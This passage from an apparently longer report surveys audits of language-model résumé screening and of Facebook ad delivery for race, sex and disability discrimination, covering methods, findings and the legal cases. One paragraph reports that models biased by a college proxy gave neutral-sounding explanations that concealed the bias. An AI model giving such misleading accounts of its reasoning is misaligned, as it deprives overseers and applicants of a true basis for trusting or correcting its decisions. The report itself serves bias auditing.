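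*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, which the researchers got through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, title and pronouns. The models then gave each version a hiring score from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, to check that the changes had worked. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

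The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The researchers then varied the set-up for GPT-3.5 only. The pattern held when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, left out the interviews and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. It is therefore unlikely that a quirk of the wording caused the pattern.

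*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, reports that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical. The effects were about 1–2%. A test that compared Black and white applicants without separating them by gender could have missed this, because the advantage for Black women would have offset some of the penalty for Black men.

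In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They built each candidate's profile from public labour-market data and explicitly stated the candidate's race, sex and disability. They also compared the results with experiments on human employers.

| Compared with otherwise identical candidates | Human employers | Language models |
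|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The advantage for women was worth about as much as an extra year of education. Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences. They compared ten models with their versions from before that stage. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the study of teaching applications, had suggested the same cause but could not test it.

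Few audits of language models have looked at disability. In this one, the penalty for disability is much smaller than among human employers, but disabled people seem to be the group that post-training has protected least. The researchers could read the training data for only one family of models, and its safety material contained much less about the treatment of disabled people than about race or sex.

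### An average of zero

In November 2026 the journal PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, a study by researchers at Bocconi University that tested six more recent models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models first wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 for each model and occupation. The researchers changed only the applicant's sex in the instructions. The models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries.

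Across all the occupations, the average gap in scores between men and women was close to zero. But Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women scored about 2.7% lower in occupations where they hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Kline, Rose and Walters had found that gaps at different companies cancelled out in the same way. As with the pooled pymetrics records, an auditor who looked only at the overall average would have approved a system that treats men and women differently in many occupations.

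A 2.7% gap in scores can lead to a larger gap in who gets interviewed if an employer interviews only candidates above a cut-off. In a simulation of that first selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. Suppose, for example, that women's scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90 and the cut-off is 70. Taking two points off every woman's score, a little under 3% of the average, would drop the 5% of women who scored between 70 and 72 below the cut-off.

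The study also separated two ways in which sex could affect a score, through the résumé's wording and through the applicant's stated sex. The models more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues in résumés they wrote for women. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a program they had trained could still tell from the wording whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81% of the time. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT wrote nearly 17,300 résumés for each sex, and the résumés showed similar stereotypes about age and experience. The models in the PNAS study also gave the same document different scores when the researchers changed the stated sex. A woman who used AI to write her résumé could therefore be disadvantaged by both its wording and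 its scoring.

When the prompt stated the applicant's sex, the models suggested salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. Instructions to be neutral changed little, but instructions to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). An employer could therefore easily replace a small bias with a large one in the other direction.

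The pattern by occupation has some independent support. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market, had a language model score them, and changed only the name and stated sex. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women.

None of these experiments followed real applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the PNAS study, which was in English and used the US labour market as its reference, did not measure lost jobs or wages.

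### Why the audits disagree

In the same SMC España article, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that earlier studies contradicted each other because the gaps run in opposite directions in different occupations. An audit of mostly engineering jobs would find a bias against women, and an audit of mostly nursing jobs would find a bias in their favour. This is plausible for small audits, but it doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues, who covered even more occupations, found that every post-trained model favoured women overall. The advantage for women grew with an occupation's wages, and they did not report a reversal in jobs held mostly by men. The two studies used different models, and one had the models write the résumés while the other built profiles from labour-market data. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same models, so it's unclear which difference matters.

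The way a test signals race or sex can also change the result. Most audits use names, because real résumés have names and rarely state a person's race. But names also signal class. Suppose a model doesn't use race but takes four points off the score of any applicant it classifies as poor, and it classifies 60% of applicants with distinctively Black names as poor and 30% of those with white names. A paired test would show Black names scoring 1.2 points lower on average. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class explained the callback gap in their own study. They compared names by how educated the mothers who chose them tended to be, and found little sign that it did.

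That check covered human employers in two cities, so it can't rule out a class effect in a language model. Auditors also tend to pick the names that signal race most strongly. Gaebler and colleagues, for instance, started from a sample of 100,000 names in North Carolina's voter file and kept the 20 most distinctive for each group. Such names reduce the risk that the model misses the signal, but they may also be more strongly associated with class than most people's names. Whether the model reacted to race or to class may matter little to a Black applicant who loses an interview because of her name, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the problem and to a court deciding whether there was disparate treatment.

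Stating the applicant's race or sex outright avoids the class associations of names, but few real applications do so, and a model might recognise the label as a sign that someone is testing it for bias. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested salary advice with both labels and names. With labels, the models recommended $2,408 more for men on average. With names alone, all four models again recommended more for men, but the gap varied greatly in size. In the PNAS study, when names replaced labels, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them.

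Results also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models two CVs side by side, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better for the job. All 22 chose women more often. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that the gap nearly disappeared when models rated each CV on its own. Both results can hold because a model that would rate two candidates equally must still pick one when asked to choose, and a very slight preference can then decide every close case. An employer who uses AI to rank a shortlist should therefore not rely on an audit of individual scores.

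In a side-by-side test, models may also prefer whichever candidate comes first. Suppose a model ignores sex but picks the first CV 60% of the time. If the auditor always puts the woman first, the model will seem to favour women by 60 to 40. Rozado presented every pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so neither the order nor the CVs' contents could produce a preference for one sex.

Earlier experiments had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove most bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated that kind of test on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and again found little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction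 to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, even with the anti-discrimination instructions still in place. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Most of these audits query general-purpose models with the researchers' own instructions. An employer's screening product has its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs, and may have gone through further training. If adding a careers page can produce a gap of 12%, a good result from a bare prompt is weak evidence about the product. An applicant also can't conclude from any of these studies that a particular employer's software favours or penalises them. To find that out, an auditor has to test the system as the employer uses it.

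### Whether race can be changed on its own

A paired test assumes that an auditor can change someone's race and leave everything else the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann disputes this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that being Black in the United States partly consists in having a position in society that shapes schooling, neighbourhood and work history. On her view, changing only a label therefore changes little of what race is, but removing that position and everything it shaped would not leave the same applicant with a different race.

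Mobley's résumé shows why it is hard to change only an applicant's race. An auditor could give it a typically white name and keep Morehouse College. The résumé would then describe a white graduate of a historically Black college, and a model might treat him oddly because such applicants are rare. The auditor could instead replace Morehouse with Emory, another university in Atlanta. That applicant is more typical, but his education has changed along with his race.

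Researchers designing a test must decide how to handle résumé details that can signal race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the real colleges with one of three diverse Texas universities, assigned at random, and removed mentions of husbands, wives and children. This made the comparisons cleaner but took out some of the ways in which race and sex appear on real résumés. In one of their experiments, Karvonen and Marks instead removed the names and used colleges to signal race. They added a line about membership of an alumni network, at Howard or Morehouse for Black candidates and Georgetown or Emory for white ones. They chose colleges of roughly similar standing in the same cities, but acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige.

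One reply, from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), is to study the effect of race as the decision-maker perceives it, which doesn't require changing anyone's race. A recruiter who sees only a piece of paper can respond to an applicant's life history only through what is on it, and an experimenter can change that. The reply is even stronger for software, since the model's whole input is a text and two texts can be identical except for a name.

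Sen and Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), accept that race is made up of many elements, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status, and suggest studying them separately. An auditor following this advice would change the name in one test, the college in another and the address in a third, and report the effect of each. The separate results are more useful to a developer than a single figure for the effect of race.

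Together these replies are enough to defend a positive result. If a model reliably marks down applicants called Lakisha, pointing out that race is more than a name does not excuse it. But the replies don't help much with a negative result, because if race is a bundle, a test that changed only the name has examined only one part of it. Kohler-Hausmann's objection also raises the question of which parts should be held fixed, which no experiment can answer. Keeping the college the same assumes that preferring some colleges over others is fair. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the job, like the one about diplomas at Duke Power.

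### Passing the test and discriminating anyway

Suppose a lender's software refuses everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. Of 100 Black applicants, 60 live in that postcode, and of 100 white applicants, 10 do. An auditor submits every application twice, changing only the applicant's stated race. No answer changes, so McNemar's test has no split pairs to analyze, and the causal discrimination score for race is zero. But the lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.44.

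The paired test is correct here, since the software does not use race, but it doesn't measure disparate impact. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap between groups can never exceed the causal score. Their proof doesn't rule out this example because it applies to the full range of possible inputs, where Black and white applicants are equally spread across postcodes, while real applicants are not. The researchers knew this, and give a case from 2016 in which Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly consider race but excluded many minority neighbourhoods.

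Changing the postcode instead of the race would show that the postcode affects the answer. But to work out whom the rule harms, the auditor would still need to know where real applicants live. In other cases there is nothing obvious to change. The pymetrics games, for instance, involved no names, so editing names could not have revealed the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found.

Some employers remove names before a model sees the applications. A paired test of names would then find no effect, but Gaebler and colleagues warn that this gives only limited assurance. When they removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and the models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately from what was left. This doesn't prove that the models discriminated through proxies, because the groups may also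 have differed in their qualifications.

The alumni-network experiment by Karvonen and Marks provides more direct evidence. They found that the college line alone was enough to bias models when résumés had no names. When asked to explain their reasoning before deciding, the models produced neutral-sounding explanations, so someone who read them would not have found the bias.

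## Experiments on live advertising platforms

A language model that scores résumés returns its answer to whoever sent the query, so an auditor can compare two answers directly. An advertising platform's decisions are harder to see. The platform chooses which users see an advert. A woman who never sees a job advert receives no rejection that she could challenge, and the employer who paid for the advert may not know she missed it. Researchers first studied these choices by looking at the adverts users saw, and later by buying adverts and checking who saw them.

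### Arrest adverts beside names

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) describes a Google search for Sweeney's name that brought up an advert hinting at an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record for her in its database. It did have arrest records for two women called Kristen, but searches for their names brought up none of the company's adverts.

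To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney took 63 first names that are much more common among either Black or white Americans, many of them from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, and found real people online who had those names. She searched for their full names, 2,184 in all, on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's adverts, and counted how many of Instant Checkmate's adverts suggested an arrest.

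| Site | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | 291 of 488 adverts (60%) | 308 of 638 adverts (48%) |
| Google.com | 335 of 366 adverts (92%) | 53 of 66 adverts (80%) |

The gap on Reuters.com has a z-score of about 3.8, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some names went against the pattern. Dustin, a name given mostly to white people, drew arrest adverts 81% of the time, while Imani, a name given mostly to Black people, drew neutral wording 75% of the time. The percentages leave out part of the difference on Google.com, where the company's adverts of any kind appeared 366 times for Black-identifying names and 66 times for white-identifying ones.

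Sweeney could not tell whether the advertiser, Google's software or the public's clicks had caused the gap. Instant Checkmate's founders told her that they gave Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. But Google let advertisers supply several versions of an advert and gradually showed more of whichever version got the most clicks. If people clicked on "arrested?" more often beside a Black name, the software would show it there more often, even if the advertiser had supplied the same versions for every name.

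### Simulated users and a permutation test

Sweeney also knew which word to count because she had already noticed the pattern. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, a program that could find differences nobody had thought to look for. AdFisher also ran true experiments, because it assigned the trait being tested at random.

At the time, Google's Ad Settings page let users see and edit some of what the company had inferred about them, including their sex. AdFisher opened 1,000 browsers with no history, so that each looked like a new user, and set half to female and half to male. They all visited the 100 most popular employment websites and then the Times of India's site, where AdFisher recorded the adverts Google served. The computer could run only ten browsers at once and adverts change over time, so AdFisher compared each simulated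 user only with the others in the same batch of ten.

AdFisher then trained a classifier, a program that predicted from the adverts alone whether a user's gender was set to male or female. It learned from 900 of the users and was right about 93% of the other 100, compared with about half for guessing. Testing it on users it had not learned from ensured that it was not just memorising chance patterns in the data.

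AdFisher used a permutation test, which compares the real result with the results of relabelling the users at random. A z-test would have been unsafe because it assumes independent results. The simulated users all drew adverts from the same advertisers' budgets, so money spent showing an advert to one user was not available for another.

For example, a batch might contain two simulated men, who see an advert nine and eight times, and two simulated women, who see it twice and once. There are six ways to label two of the four users as men, and only the true one gives the men such a large lead. If the gender setting made no difference, all six would be equally likely, so the chance of a lead this large would be 1 in 6. One batch is therefore weak evidence, but if three batches come out the same way, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible labellings, and the chance falls to 1 in 216.

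AdFisher applied this test to the classifier's accuracy, using a million random relabellings. Even after a correction for running several experiments, chance alone would have produced such accuracy less than one time in 20,000. The two adverts that best identified a simulated man were for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. The simulated men saw them 1,852 times and the simulated women 318 times.

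When Datta and colleagues repeated the May 2014 experiment that July, the two adverts appeared only 48 times in total, compared with 2,170 before. All 48 went to simulated men, but that was too few for a statistically significant result. Their other three experiments on sex were also inconclusive. Advertisers can start or stop campaigns at any time, so the failed repeat doesn't show that the first result was wrong, but that result can't be assumed to be a lasting feature of Google's adverts.

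Because AdFisher had assigned the gender setting at random, the setting must have caused the difference in May. Datta and colleagues still could not say who was responsible, because their simulated users could record only the adverts that appeared. The coaching service might have asked for men, Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers might have outbid the service for advertising space shown to women.

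Not every difference between groups is harmful. In another experiment, simulated users who had visited websites about disability saw an advert for standing wheelchairs 508 times, and the control group never saw it. Datta and colleagues note that many people would be comfortable with men and women seeing different adverts for clothes, and they do not claim to have a scientific method for deciding when discrimination is wrong.

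### Buying the adverts

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. Because they placed the adverts themselves, they knew that the adverts were not targeted at men or white people. They ran the adverts they were comparing at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and looked at who saw them.

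An advertiser chooses the audience, but it rarely pays enough to reach everyone in it. Facebook decides which members of the audience see the advert, a step called ad delivery. Each time there is space for an advert on someone's page, Facebook holds an auction and picks the advert with the highest total value:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

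This formula can produce a gap the advertiser never wanted. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 per click on a job advert, and the software estimates that a certain man has a 2% chance of clicking and a certain woman a 1% chance. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 20 cents in the auction for the man and 10 cents in the one for the woman. If the best rival advert is worth 15 cents in both, only the man sees the job advert.

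Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown of who had seen an advert by gender and area, but not by race. It also let them upload a list of people they wanted to reach. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's name, address and race, to build lists in which a person's location revealed their race.

| Where the voters live | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
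| Around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Around Charlotte, Greensboro and the two Greenvilles | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

If an advert for audience A reached 300 people around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and 700 in the other areas, about 30% of the people who saw it were white. The researchers ran the same advert for audience B, in which the racial groups swapped areas, to check whether location was the real cause. If people around Charlotte were simply more interested in luxury flats, the apparent racial gap would reverse. About 10% of deliveries went to users outside these areas, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not infer those users' race.

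The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different images. The audience for lumber job adverts was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor adverts was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% Black for taxi driver adverts. For housing, the audience was about 73% Black for luxury rentals and 51% Black for cheap houses to buy.

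The housing adverts ran for both audiences A and B. The job adverts ran only for a larger audience without the swap, so regional differences could explain some of the racial gap for jobs. Those differences could not explain the gap between men and women, which Facebook reported directly.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook had shown the lumber advert to more men because men had clicked on it more. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square but a computer could still read the picture. When the researchers targeted all US adults, the adverts with invisible "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% men for those with invisible "female" pictures. Users could not react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the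 images and predicting who would be interested.

In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each advert had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

After HUD sued Facebook over housing adverts in 2019, the company said HUD had "no evidence" that the platform's delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues provided evidence with these experiments, though only about their own adverts, and they did not claim that every lumber advert would reach the same audience.

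### Competing bids and user activity

An advert shown to an audience that is half women may reach 60% men because more men were online that day or because other advertisers were bidding more for women, so the skew is not suspicious by itself. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. It reached more men, although women who saw it were more likely to click. They concluded that other advertisers' bids made women more expensive to reach, so the advert lost more of the auctions for them.

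For example, if it costs one cent to show a job advert to a man and two cents to show it to a woman, $10 buys 1,000 views by men or 500 by women. A system designed to get the most views for the money will show the advert to men, without assessing who would suit the job.

Ali and colleagues checked this by running one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men with the smallest budgets and less than 45% men with the largest. So prices affect who sees an advert, and an employer with little money may reach fewer women without knowing it.

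To separate this effect from Facebook's own predictions, the researchers compared adverts that ran at the same time, with the same budget and audience, rather than comparing any single advert with a 50–50 split. The lumber advert and the taxi advert faced the same rival advertisers, and the same people were online for both, so neither prices nor user activity can explain why one reached mostly white people and the other mostly Black people. But women still miss out on jobs when adverts cost more to show to them, so an auditor who wants to know how much women lose overall has to count the effect of prices as well.

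### Jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could still argue that more men than women in the audience were qualified for lumber work, and that its software was matching people to jobs they could do. US employment law allows a preference based on qualifications that the job really requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this defence by advertising pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but different proportions of male and female workers.

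| Job | Employer or industry with more women | Employer or industry with fewer women | Trials with a significant gap: Facebook | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart (over 50% women) | Domino's (2%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

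Someone who can deliver groceries for Instacart can usually deliver pizzas for Domino's. If Facebook's choice of who saw each advert depended only on qualifications, prices and who was online, women should have made up about the same share of both audiences. Their share was higher for the Instacart advert in every trial, and the audiences for the other two pairs of adverts also followed the existing gender make-up of the workforce. The software had probably learned from past behaviour who tended to respond to which employer.

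Imana and colleagues used neutral text and images, linked every advert to a real vacancy and spent $50 on each. They first chose the "conversion" setting, which tells the platform to look for people likely to act on the advert. That choice might have explained the gap, so they repeated the Facebook trials with a setting that asks only for as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each job. The advertiser's choice of setting could therefore add to the gap but was not its only cause.

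LinkedIn didn't report the sex of the people who saw an advert, so the researchers adapted the voter-record method, listing only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half. They found almost no sign of a gap on LinkedIn. The single significant result, in a sales trial, barely passed the threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about which advert more women saw. Across nine independent trials, a platform that treated both adverts alike would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹).

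The LinkedIn trials could also have missed a modest gap. LinkedIn hid the location when two or fewer people in a county had seen an advert, which removed 31% to 44% of the views from one set of trials. In one sales trial, the researchers could infer the viewer's sex for only 305 views of one advert and 358 of the other, so a difference of less than about 7.6 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. Still, the same method revealed large gaps on Facebook, so the contrast between the two platforms is probably real.

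Pairing the adverts does not rule out every difference between men and women. Women might be more interested in driving for Instacart than for Domino's, and Facebook's predictions might be accurate. But being likely to click on a job advert does not make someone more qualified for the job. Showing people adverts for employers where others like them already work will also help to keep workforces as they are. When Imana and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether US employment law applied to a platform in this situation.

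The experiments cost close to $5,000 and took several months to prepare. The method also requires pairs of employers with equal requirements and published figures on who works there, and the researchers found only three such pairs.

### When seeing the advert is the harm

In studies of job adverts, the harm falls on people who don't see the advert. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines adverts from for-profit colleges in the United States, which may instead harm the people who see them. These colleges have a record of poor financial outcomes for their graduates, and critics have accused them of targeting racial minorities in their marketing. Black students make up 25% of the student body at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

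The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. For example, they paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. All six colleges offered online, part-time degrees, so distance from campus mattered less, and none was very selective. As in the 2019 study, the researchers used voter records and location to infer the race of people who saw each advert.

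With neutral images, Facebook's parent company, Meta, showed the for-profit colleges' adverts to relatively more Black users than it did the public colleges' adverts. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The gap grew when the researchers used images like those in the colleges' own marketing. They also advertised three colleges whose recruitment or marketing had drawn legal scrutiny, and Meta again showed these adverts to relatively more Black users than those for public colleges.

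Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs. The colleges in a pair may differ in academic standing, and some users may already know one of the names. Imana and colleagues argue that a platform that doesn't discriminate should deliver both adverts to similar proportions of each racial group, whatever the colleges' rankings. Their standard is reasonable as a test for disparate impact, but it would be less convincing as proof of disparate treatment.

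### Meta's system for narrowing the gaps

Some of these audits changed how Meta delivers adverts. In 2022 the company settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing adverts. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but not to education adverts. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the terms of the settlement and the system.

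The settlement uses a measure called variance, which is not the usual statistical meaning of the word:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the difference between a group's expected share and its actual share

The actual share is the group's share of the advert's impressions (the times it appeared). The expected share is the group's share of all advert impressions, from any advertiser, that the chosen audience received over the previous 30 days. If women's expected share is 50% and their actual share is 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. This means a tenth of the impressions would have to move from men to women to close the gap.

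Meta's system measures this gap while an advert is running, then raises or lowers its bids for particular users on the advertiser's behalf. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates their race from surname and zip code, as auditors do when records don't include race. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance must be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of adverts and no more than 10% by estimated race for 81%.

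Imana and colleagues found that Meta could meet these targets without helping the people who had been missing out. Suppose an advert reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each, and each sex's expected share is 50%. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the advert a second time to 200 of the same women, without reaching any more women. It could also show the advert to 200 fewer men, which would bring the variance to zero by taking the opportunity away from some men. Researchers call this levelling down.

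The targets also give every advert the same weight, however many impressions it receives. If 92 small adverts with 1,000 impressions each met the standard and eight large ones with a million each did not, Meta would pass the target for sex, even though the adverts that met the standard made up only about 1% of impressions. The researchers showed that the terms allow this, but did not show that Meta does it.

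They then tested the system by running the same real adverts with and without it, using only the access any advertiser has. The system reduced variance, but it also raised the cost per person, so the adverts reached fewer different people for the same money. An advertiser would not know why, because Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system changes their bids. The researchers also tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore comes from how Meta designed its system, and reducing discrimination does not require it.

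An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets, but Meta proposed the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from summary figures that Meta supplies. It runs no test adverts and gets no information on costs, so it could not have found the problem that Imana and colleagues did. It would also be unlikely to notice if Meta's counts of who saw an advert were wrong.

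### Simple tests and the burden of proof

The campaign group Global Witness used a much simpler and cheaper design. In 2021 it bought Facebook adverts in the UK that linked to real job vacancies, asked Facebook to show them to adults of either sex, and took the results from Facebook's own report. Men made up 96% of the people shown an advert for mechanics and 75% of those shown one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses.

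Global Witness did not match jobs by their requirements, so Meta could reply that more men than women are qualified mechanics. To prove what caused the gap, the group would have needed a design more like that of Imana and colleagues. But in European equality law, a complainant does not have to establish the cause at the start, only facts from which a court or equality body can presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, which must show that it did not discriminate. Against a claim of indirect discrimination, it can do this by showing that the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

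Global Witness ran similar tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In February 2025 the institute held that the tests established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it. Meta is far better placed than any outsider to explain such results, because it knows what its software predicted about each user and what other advertisers were bidding.

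France's Défenseur des droits, the public body that handles discrimination complaints, also found in October 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts indirectly discriminated by sex. Meta disagreed. Neither finding is legally binding, so neither body could force Meta to change its software. Even so, the two findings show that an outsider may be able to make a platform explain itself without spending much, provided the law puts the burden of explanation on the platform.

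The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, as Alanah Vargas reported in *USA: Meta faces lawsuit over alleged racial bias in targeted college ads*. The group alleges that Meta steers some education adverts towards white users and others towards Black users, even when the advertiser's criteria are neutral, according to PYMNTS's summary of an article by David Brody for the Brookings Institution. The 2024 experiment on college adverts found a similar pattern. The judge has let the case go ahead, which Brody calls a breakthrough for holding companies responsible for their algorithms.

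In an earlier US case, Facebook argued that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Ali and colleagues called this claim about advertisers misleading, because Facebook's software had sent identically targeted adverts to very different audiences. The Equal Rights Center still has to prove its case. To let it continue, the judge had to decide only that the facts the Center alleges would break the law if true.

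## What people without AI expertise contribute, and what stops them

Few outside tests for discrimination require much knowledge of machine learning. Global Witness, for example, tested how Facebook delivers job adverts without knowing how the software predicts clicks. The auditor has to choose a fair comparison, find enough people or test cases, record every answer in the same way, and know the job and the law well enough to tell which gaps matter. A recruiter would know, though a specialist in neural networks might not, that a forklift licence is essential for one warehouse job and only useful for another, and so whether to hold it fixed in a comparison.

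Many auditors are non-specialists, people with no training in building or researching AI. They include journalists, campaigners, ordinary users and computer scientists from other fields. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) explains how an independent organisation or a community can examine an opaque system for practices that harm protected groups. Some technical knowledge still helps. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time may mistake that variation for prejudice.

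### What other fields of computing brought

Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on several of the Facebook audits, came from privacy research. In 2010 she showed that an advertiser could learn private facts about a Facebook user by aiming an advert so narrowly that only that person could see it. If the advert was limited to women interested in women and Facebook reported a view, the advertiser learned the user's sexual orientation, which she might have hidden. The later audits used the same kind of report to work out the race and sex of a whole audience.

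Anupam Datta and Michael Tschantz, two of the three people behind AdFisher, had studied information flow, a topic in computer security. A program keeps an input secret if changing that input never changes anything an outsider can see. AdFisher treated a user's sex as the secret input and tested whether changing it changed the adverts.

Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson had measured large online networks before they worked with Aniko Hannák and others on a 2014 study of prices on shopping websites. People who measure networks expect noise, so the study included control accounts that made identical requests at the same time. If two identical accounts see different prices for 5% of products, and a volunteer's account differs from one of them for 15%, only about ten percentage points need an explanation other than noise.

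Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou brought automatic test generation from software testing and used it in Themis. Software testers also use a method called metamorphic testing when nobody knows a program's correct output. The tester states how the output should change when the input changes. For example, adding a relevant certificate to a CV should never lower its score. If the certificate adds five points to a man's CV but only two to a woman's otherwise identical CV, the auditor has found unequal treatment without knowing what either score should be.

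Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein, who work on human-computer interaction, contributed interviews and diary studies that show how people come to suspect a system.

### Choosing a test from what can be observed

Whatever their background, auditors can run only the tests that their access allows.

| What the auditor can see or do | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| See some outputs, but not the inputs | Very little, since an unusual input could explain an unusual output |
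| See past decisions and each person's group | Selection rates |
| Also know the correct answer for each person | Error rates |
| Have the company run a fixed list of inputs | Paired tests written in advance |
| Submit inputs and see each answer at once | Searches in which each answer determines the next input |

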